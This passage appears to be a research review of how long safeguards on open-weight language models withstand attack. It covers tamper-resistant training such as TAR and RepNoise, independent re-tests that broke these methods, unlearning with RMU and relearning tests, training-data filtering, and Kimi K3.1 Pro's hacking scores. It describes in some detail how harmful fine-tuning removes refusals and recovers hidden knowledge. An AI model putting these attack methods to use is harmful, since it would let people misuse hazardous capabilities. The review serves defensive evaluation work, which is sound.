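Cloaking also has drawbacks for its users. Glaze leaves more visible marks on art with flat colours, and Spawning found that Glaze took 20 minutes to process one picture on a fast laptop. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who trust the cloak may take the risk of posting photographs they would otherwise have kept offline. Hönig and colleagues make the same point about art.

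The Glaze team replies that artists are losing work now, that legal remedies may take years, and that most artists understand the protection is imperfect. The team also warns on its website that a future algorithm could expose art that Glaze once protected. An unreliable cloak may well be better than none for an artist who has to post work online to find customers, as long as it doesn't change what the artist posts.

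That decision would be easier if artists could tell how well a cloak protects a particular picture, but Hönig and colleagues found that existing tools didn't let them. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) addresses the problem of predicting protection for individual works. An artist could use a prediction based on today's image generators to spot a weak cloak, but not to learn whether a cloak will work against future generators.

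## How long have tamper-resistant training methods held?

A developer who releases an open-weight model has an advantage over an artist who cloaks their work, because the developer can train the model before anyone else has the weights. So far this advantage has not protected models for long. Researchers overturned the claims for the two best-documented methods, RepNoise and TAR, within seven months of their publication. Later methods have mostly slowed attackers down or made the model less useful.

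### Why ordinary refusal training comes off

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker who wants help with malware only has to undo the refusal training.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) gives evidence for this from three code-writing models. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0. After harmful fine-tuning, probes on the later layers still scored above 0.97, almost the same as before, although the models now complied with the great majority of harmful requests. Their internal activity still contained the information that a request was harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal.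 A probe may partly pick up on vocabulary, so the result doesn't prove that the models had ever used the same information to refuse.

Fine-tuning is also quick, because each update moves the weights in the direction that most rapidly lowers the error on the attacker's examples. If $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ updates, $L_h$ the error on harmful examples and $\eta$ the size of the step, then

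$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L_h(\theta_t).$$

Ordinary refusal training isn't designed to reduce the size of $\nabla L_h$, the gradient of the loss on harmful data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model answer harmful requests.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

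Zloczower and colleagues group their fifteen methods by strategy. Twelve mainly use anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use self-destruction, which ruins the model's general capability if it learns that behaviour.

RepNoise is an anchoring method. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers, and RepNoise trains the model so that the numbers for harmful material look like random noise at every layer. This should leave fine-tuning little useful structure to build on. According to Qi and colleagues, the original claim was that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. RepNoise's developers acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break it.

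SEAM uses self-destruction. Suppose an attacker makes one small update to lower $L_h$. The model's error on ordinary tasks, $L_c$, then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_h\cdot\nabla L_c.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and $L_c$ rises. SEAM trains the model so that they do, which makes the model worse at other tasks with each step towards harmful answers. SDD, another self-destruction method, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Fine-tuning that undoes this training is meant to damage the model's ability to follow instructions as well.

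The approximation holds only for small steps near the released weights. After many updates both gradients have changed, and they may no longer conflict.

### How a defence represents its future attacker

The developer has to train against attacks that haven't happened yet. Zloczower and colleagues found four ways of representing them.

| What the developer prepares for | What the training does | Examples |
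|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights or internal activity, up to a set size | Keeps the model safe under the worst such change | Vaccine, VAA |
| Fine-tuning that builds on the model's existing representations | Removes useful structure from the representations of harmful material | RepNoise |
| A short simulated attack | Makes the simulated attack end badly for the attacker | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
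| Fine-tuning that lowers the harmful error | Ties lower harmful error to worse performance on ordinary tasks | SEAM, SDD |

The simulated attack is the most general of these. Zloczower and colleagues call it look-ahead defence and write its objective as

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;D_h).$$

$\theta$ is the set of weights the developer will release. The first term, $L_{\text{align}}$, is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on other tasks. SimAttack represents an attack on a copy of the model, usually by fine-tuning it briefly on harmful examples, $D_h$. The attacked copy has weights $\theta'$. $R$ is a penalty for anything the developer doesn't want in that copy, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the sum small, so the developer is looking for starting weights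 from which the attack achieves little.

The strategy depends on $R$. If $R$ penalises the attacked copy for complying with harmful requests, the method is a form of anchoring. CTRAP is a self-destruction method because its $R$ penalises the copy for still working properly in ordinary conversation.

TAR is an anchoring method. To guard dangerous knowledge, it first scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text, much as RepNoise does, and then runs 750 rounds of look-ahead training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the choice of penalty made a large difference. When the developers rewarded high error in the attacked copy, the model learned to make the error shoot up in the first few steps of the attack, but the error was low in later steps. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, measured by how evenly the copy spread its predictions over the possible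 next words.

TAR was trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps each, but its developers tested it against attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Its protection therefore had to extend to attacks almost 80 times longer than those in training. Zloczower and colleagues see a version of this problem in all four approaches, because each is designed for a limited attacker and nothing maintains the protection once the weights are public.

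### The claims for RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise appeared in May 2024 and TAR in August. TAR's developers tested it with 28 fine-tuning attacks meant to restore biosecurity knowledge to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the attacks, the protected model answered 31.3% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly on average, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The unprotected model scored 70.5%, and a model treated with RMU, an earlier unlearning method, scored 57.7%. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other, harmless subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

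An average over 28 attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. The TAR paper acknowledges that the method was not robust to two of the 28, both of which used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains only a small number of weights. The paper suggests that later work could easily fix this.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. In the same comparison, the rate for RepNoise was 74.5%, though on an older underlying model.

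In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested both methods, starting with the developers' own attacks. For RepNoise, they used the same model, code and data, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had not done. They ran the attack five times at each of several intensities. At two intensities, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

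The results for TAR were similar. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised WMDP accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model. The developers' figures fell within the range of these results, so they had not misreported them. But one run is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. For example, an attack that works one time in three will work at least once in five attempts about 87% of the time.

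Other small changes to the tests also exposed weaknesses. Both defences failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' fine-tuning software with a widely used standard program. With no fine-tuning, the first public version of TAR answered more than 45% of the WMDP questions correctly when they were formatted as a conversation, so it had evidently kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

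TAR's developers had meanwhile found a mistake in their training data and released a corrected version, which didn't have this last problem. But it often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with gibberish. It scored 4.8% on school-level maths problems, against 74.4% for the original model, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, 32.2% instead of 22.2% on one test. The correction couldn't change copies of the first version that people had already downloaded.

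*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed in its 2024 preprint that TAR withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the abstract of the 2025 conference version claimed only hundreds.

RepNoise lasted about seven months from first publication to the December re-test, and TAR lasted about four. TAR's figure is arguably zero, because two of the attacks in its own paper succeeded.

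### Testing more models and more attacks

Until 2026, each research team tended to test its defence with its own attacks and its own measure of harm, which made the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. For each model and attack, they searched for the version of the attack that most damaged safety without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to someone making a harmful request.

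All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Some were base models without the usual refusal training, so a high score doesn't always mean that a safeguard failed. The five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences are more informative. The worst attack on the undefended model produced a score of 0.88. CRL, which alters the model's internal representations, lowered this only to 0.87, while TAR lowered it by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Less than a third of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

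Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, yet the average harm score stayed at 0.70 or above. A model that weak probably can't give much expert help, so StrongREJECT may sometimes give high scores to answers that only sound useful.

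Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used little training and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned Booster for this attack, it cut the harm score of the Qwen3-8B model from 0.56 to 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harm scores, so such a defence could be valuable to a company whose customers weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two defences the researchers tuned kept the score below 0.82.

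These estimates of how long protection lasts are well below developers' claims. Casper and colleagues write that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best methods within dozens of steps. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the same review, put the best result confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps. Larger models don't seem to be harder to attack, although the evidence is preliminary. Under one type of attack, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

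*TamperTest* compares eleven models by checking them every 100 steps during an attack. At each check it multiplies safety, the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong, by capability, the share of ordinary questions it gets right. The final score is in effect the average over the attack:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the accompanying text. It averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. A model that guessed would get three quarters of the hazardous questions wrong and score 0.75 for safety. TAR answered only about 8% of them correctly, so it was probably failing to give valid answers at all. The best of the defended Llama models, trained with latent adversarial training, scored 0.321. An undefended model from a slightly newer release scored 0.316, a negligible difference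 with only 100 questions in each test.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) against an attacker who simply trains for longer. They applied each defence to Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr, which each have seven or eight billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model, and an undefended counterpart, on harmful examples for three epochs (complete passes through the data) at each of three learning rates, which set the size of each update. This produced 72 defended runs, and they measured harm and capability at 21 points in each.

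In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by a mean of 0.372, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs harm increased during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model.

A rise in a model's harm score is weak evidence that its defence has broken, because the score could rise slightly and still be low. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. On Llama-2 at the same rate, fine-tuning raised the Vaccine-defended model's harm score from 0.013 to 0.393 without reducing its capability, which rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

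The one clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harm never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. The defended model was also less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, and its capability fell to 0.378 by the end of the attack at the highest rate. On Qwen3 with VAA, harm at the highest rate peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score from guessing. VAA is an anchoring method, but here it behaved more like a self-destruct method. CTRAP is meant to make the model self-destruct, but on Zephyr harm rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

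Zloczower and colleagues list several limitations. They ran each experiment only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between defences. They used one dataset and one training objective, and varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples the attacker had. Their capability test had only 600 questions, and they had also used it to choose settings for some defences. The attacks stopped after three epochs, so VAA might have failed on Zephyr with more training.

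The experiment also covered only six of the fifteen methods. It did not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, so it is not evidence for or against SEAM. The results probably overstate how well the six tested defences hold up, because the attacker did not try to adapt to any of them.

### Why one fixed budget is misleading

A test that stops after a set number of steps can make a defence look stronger than it is. It may stop before harm appears, and if it measures the model only at the end, it may miss an earlier version that was more useful to the attacker. An attacker can save copies during training and keep the most useful one, so the attack succeeds if the model is harmful and capable halfway through, even if further training ruins it. Qwen3 trained with VAA was more harmful at its peak than at the end, which a single final measurement would not have shown.

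A more useful test plots harm and capability together against the attacker's effort. If $H(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the harm and capability scores after effort $t$, and the attacker needs at least $h$ and $c$, then the cost of that attack is

$$\min\{\,t : H(t)\ge h \text{ and } C(t)\ge c\,\}.$$

The same measurement on an undefended model shows how much the defence adds. If an undefended model reaches both thresholds after 100 steps and a defended one after 2,000, the defence has multiplied the computation the attacker needs by about 20. A developer could compare that figure with an attacker's budget. A pass or fail at 1,000 steps doesn't provide it, and neither does an average over the whole attack, like *TamperTest*'s, in which a long safe period can hide a short harmful one.

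Researchers who study attacks on other machine-learning systems already recommend checking that doubling the attacker's effort doesn't increase success. Testers also need to repeat each attack, as Qi and colleagues did, and try several kinds, because a curve of success against effort from one run of one attack may not represent others. Even a well-tested curve for fine-tuning leaves out other kinds of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that somebody running a model on their own machine may not need to change the weights, because manipulating its prompts or internal activity can take far fewer resources.

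### The newest defences

No defence published from June 2026 onwards has clearly passed such a test run by independent researchers, although the developers of a few have reported promising results. PATCHER, from June 2026, addresses TAR's most obvious weakness by simulating attacks of 300 steps instead of 64. It saves computing by reusing each simulated attack for 1,000 updates to the defended model.

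*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that in its main test, 18.2% of harmful requests succeeded after an attack on a PATCHER model, compared with 56.0% for ordinary refusal training and 91.2% for TAR. But the attacker used the same collection of harmful examples that PATCHER had trained against. When the attacker used examples from one of the other collections, the success rate was 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for ordinary refusal training, so PATCHER lost most of its advantage over ordinary refusal training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

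Simulating longer attacks may not solve this. PATCHER found large gains from lengthening the simulation from 50 steps to 300, and smaller ones after that. It also derives an upper limit on the error in the defender's training signal, which has two parts. One part shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one, but the other grows with the length of the real attack, whatever the defender does.

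*Gradient Immunity* (August 2026) instead proposes releasing most of a model's weights for users to train while protecting a small safety-critical part, for example by encrypting it. Its claims exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but a determined attacker would have good reason to try, and showing that the defence survives ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't show how many resources such an attempt would take.

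The most encouraging result is for image generators. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (October 2026) describes how developers can help artists by training a model to respond strongly to pictures cloaked with Mist. The attacker then retrains part of the model to remove this response. The protection score measures how differently the model treats cloaked and uncloaked versions of a picture. After 20 epochs of attack, a model trained against long simulated attacks still scored 0.622, while two simpler versions scored 0.118 and 0.107. The experiment covered one older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the attack used 73 paintings by Monet. The result supports training against longer simulated attacks, but it is weak evidence about whether a language model can keep refusing dangerous requests.

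Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published a method called BECON in November. Their starting point is an earlier idea for slowing an attacker by distorting the landscape of harmful error, so that it curves very sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The ratio between the two curvatures is the condition number, $\kappa$. For a simple bowl-shaped landscape with its lowest point at $\theta^*$, a standard result is that

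$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2.$$

With $\kappa=10$, this guarantees that the attacker covers almost the whole distance in 1,000 steps. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, up to 37% of the squared distance could remain. But the formula gives only a minimum rate of progress, and raising $\kappa$ lowers that minimum without preventing the attack from going faster.

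Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a limit on how quickly the error can fall. This limit depends on both the condition number and the steepness of the landscape, so BECON also tries to put the released model on a plateau, where harmful fine-tuning makes little progress at first. But the limit depends on the steepness along the attacker's whole path, and BECON flattens only the area immediately around the released weights. The proof also assumes a landscape with a single valley, which large language models don't have.

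Nguyen and colleagues report that, in their own experiments, BECON was robust against attackers who fine-tuned only on harmful data and varied how they trained, and that it largely preserved the model's general usefulness. BECON appeared only in November, so other researchers have had little time to try breaking it.

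## How long does removed or withheld knowledge stay out of a model?

The methods in the previous section mostly try to stop a model from using what it knows. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge, and data filtering tries to keep the model from learning it in the first place. Researchers have usually been able to undo unlearning with a short round of fine-tuning. Data filtering has held up much longer in tests on biology, but it did little to reduce the hacking ability of a large model released in October 2026.

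### Hidden, erased and never learned

Suppose three models each score 25% on a four-option test about dangerous viruses, no better than guessing. The first still has the answers in its weights, but later training stops it from giving them. The second had the answers until later training destroyed them, and the third never saw them. An attacker would much prefer the first model, because anyone who finds a way to reach its hidden knowledge doesn't have to supply that knowledge.

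Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure precisely. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that all the training text said so. If unlearning really erased this fact, the weights afterwards should look the same in both worlds, apart from the usual randomness of training. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. The fact is gone if and only if

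$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under this definition, a model that has lost a fact completely carries no more trace of it than one that never learned it. Checking the definition directly would mean training the same model many times with different facts, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### Unlearning with WMDP and RMU

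*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents both a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and a method for removing the knowledge it covers. The questions are on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The paper describes 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public set.

The team withheld 122 biology questions because its experts considered them too sensitive to publish, and used them as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that WMDP is a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, although Qi and colleagues later found cases where it wasn't.

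The paper calls its unlearning method CUT, but most researchers now know it as RMU. It fine-tunes the model on two collections of text, one about the hazardous subject and one about ordinary subjects. Let $M_0(x)$ be the original model's internal activity at a chosen layer when it reads text $x$, and $M_u(x)$ the same for the model being trained. For hazardous text $x_f$, training reduces

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_u(x_f)-(M_0(x_f)+c\,h)\rVert^2,$$

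which pushes the activity a distance set by $c$ in the direction $h$. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, $h$ points from expert to novice. They find it by telling the original model that it is an expert in, say, bioterrorism, then telling it that it is a novice, and subtracting one pattern of activity from the other. For ordinary text $x_r$, training reduces

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_u(x_r)-M_0(x_r)\rVert^2,$$

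which keeps the activity where it was. The total is $L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, and a larger $\alpha$ protects more of the model's general ability.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge, and guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
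| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Some of the damage doesn't show in the MMLU averages. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security, the ordinary subjects closest to the removed ones.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge was still there. Probes reading the model's internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. Yi-34B still produced gibberish after a seven-hour automated search for prompts that would extract an answer, though the search had worked quickly on the original model. They concluded that their method did more than hide the information superficially.

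Deeb and Roger cite a paper from August 2024 that contradicted this conclusion five months after WMDP. It had the same lead author, Nathaniel Li, and in it people extracted the knowledge from an RMU model using hand-written prompts. Evidently the automated attack had failed because it was weak, and the probes had failed to detect knowledge that the model could still use.

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for companies that keep their weights private. They didn't claim that it would withstand an attacker who could retrain the model, so a successful fine-tuning attack doesn't refute them, but it does show how much protection the method would give an open-weight model.

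### How relearning tests work

In the simplest relearning test, the tester trains the model on the removed facts again and measures how quickly its score recovers. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, but the tester needs to know what counts as fast, because a model that never had the facts would also learn them eventually. Slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because a method like RepNoise might slow fine-tuning without removing anything.

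Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that the attacker doesn't supply. They divide a set of largely unrelated removed facts into five parts, retrain the model on four, and test it on the fifth. Learning when one event happened shouldn't help a model work out when an unrelated event happened. If the score on the fifth part also recovers, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the retraining only made it accessible.

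They ran this test mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B, with three collections of facts that the model had learned in its original training: the years of major 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each part contained 157 questions. They tried three unlearning methods. One was RMU, another raised the model's error on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They only counted unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by at most 5%.

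They compared the retrained model with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three collections. This figure slightly exaggerates how much knowledge came back, because a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%. But the unlearned model would have regained 28 of the original's 35 points above guessing, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

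In tests on the collection of years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning until the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the removed dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. A model protected with RepNoise recovered as fully as its unprotected counterpart.

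The test depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays, retrained on four fifths of them, scored at most 31.2% on the rest. They also built a model in which the knowledge was certain to be hidden rather than removed. They trained the birthdays into the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

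The only result in favour of unlearning also came from the birthdays. When the model had learned them by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, not far above chance. The third, RMU, still failed. Knowledge from recent fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to erase, so a researcher who tests unlearning on freshly taught facts will probably overestimate how well it works on older ones.

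A low recovery rate wouldn't prove a method had erased anything. If training hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering four fifths of the facts might not expose the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger had to remove the skill-based questions from WMDP before using it.

Researchers were still using RMU for comparison in late 2026. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a method that scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU, on two small models. Question-answering accuracy can't show whether a method erased the knowledge or hid it better. *K-Bench* (2026) describes other methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, for instance by editing its internal activity. These may suit a company that runs its own model, but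 anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the intervention.

### Deep Ignorance

In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data and retrain, because the datasets are so large. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues did it with a filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The filter saved compute by checking most documents only for keywords. A language model first listed technical terms from 24,453 biology documents that the WMDP team had collected for unlearning. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on documents that experts or a language model had labelled, then sorted the remaining 8% into documents to keep and documents to remove. The whole process took about a day and a half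 on 80 high-end chips.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of their 6.9-billion-weight model, first on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion with a higher share of instructional and specialist material. One version was trained on unfiltered data. Another used the strictest filter, which removed every document the keyword check flagged, including many harmless ones. A third used the classifier to put some harmless documents back into the final stage of training.

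They also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer to the WMDP biology questions would score 46%. A model with no knowledge of the subject could learn this trick and score well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each.

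The filtered models did no better than guessing on this second version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, reading comprehension or common sense. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models beat the unfiltered one but did slightly worse than circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

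Filtering had a clear advantage once the attacker could fine-tune the model. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two chips. They ran this attack four times, varying how much of the model it changed.

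O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, even though the articles didn't teach specialist biology, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge even more clearly than Deeb and Roger's test, because the fine-tuning data contained none of the removed facts. An attacker would have to find documents that teach a filtered model the missing subject, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting good ones could be the main obstacle.

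The experiment favoured filtering in two ways. The keyword list came from the same documents later used in the attack, and WMDP's creators had chosen those documents to match the test. A real developer would have to filter out dangerous material without knowing exactly which facts an attacker might want. The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a strong model.

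Rosati and colleagues doubt how far the result extends, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that other attacks would probably extract more from their models than the attacks they tried.

### What filtering did not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

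This might not help an attacker much, since someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But a model with a search tool could find papers by itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

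Filtering also seems to work poorly for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two groups that removed toxic or other harmful text from training data and sometimes got models that were less robust to hostile prompts. They suggest that this is because a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without precise information, whereas explaining a laboratory technique requires details that only a small share of documents contain.

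Teaching the model falsehoods about the missing subject slowed fine-tuning attacks slightly at best. The team had another AI model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. The false documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

### Other filtered models and other ways to remove knowledge

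Results from other models are mixed. Casper and colleagues, whose review shares its first two authors with Deep Ignorance, cite another 2025 project in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. But filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tested it on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for a whole area of science than for narrow topics within one.

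Developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how much computation they spent on filtering, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. A larger model may also learn more from each document, so a few that slip past the filter could do more harm. Casper and colleagues treat the effect of model size as an open question.

Distillation might give a developer some of the benefits of filtering without starting again from raw text. It trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the developer uses only filtered text for this, the student sees few examples of the unwanted knowledge and doesn't inherit the original weights, where that knowledge may remain. Deep Ignorance describes a 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues used this method to make students resistant to fine-tuning. The students had at most 500 million weights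 and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps, so the test was much easier than the one in Deep Ignorance.

A developer could also keep dangerous knowledge somewhere that is easy to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could store the missing material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information in a prompt would then be an advantage. In principle, a developer could also train a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in particular weights, then delete those weights before release. The developer would still need to test how easily the model relearns the knowledge, since some of it might have ended up in the remaining weights.

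### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that a model can rebuild

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the tasks it practised, but kept general programming.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

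| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the hacking material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The version with the hacking material improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points and the version without it by 47.7, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained without the material that Moonshot removed.

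Part of the explanation may be that K3.1 Pro had learned about hacking before the cuts. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as K3 with further training, and K3 could already do some hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in tests by British and American government evaluators, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. If K3.1 Pro inherited what K3 knew, it isn't an example of a model that never had the knowledge, and general training may just have made it better at using what it already knew.

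The other likely explanation is that a model can work out much of hacking from ordinary programming. A programmer who understands how software fails can find flaws in a program without having read a guide to attacking it, whereas nobody can deduce a random birthday from other people's birthdays. A model that finds a bug so that the software's owner can fix it has done part of an attacker's work. Moonshot wanted to keep this bug-finding ability, and argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software.

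Moonshot's figures don't show how much each explanation contributed. Finding out would require training a model from scratch without any hacking material, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, and then teaching it to program well. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an area where filtering may struggle, because the same knowledge is useful for attack and defence. They also raise the possibility that, more generally, models could piece together dangerous abilities from data that a filter had correctly judged harmless. If so, the same filter would give less protection as models got better at reasoning, even if no attacker changed the weights.

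Dangerous biology is probably harder for a model to recover than hacking skills but easier than people's birthdays, because it includes both specific experimental results that a model can't derive and general laboratory reasoning that it could learn from harmless papers. The WMDP questions mostly test facts, so they may be a poor measure of how well filtering limits that reasoning.

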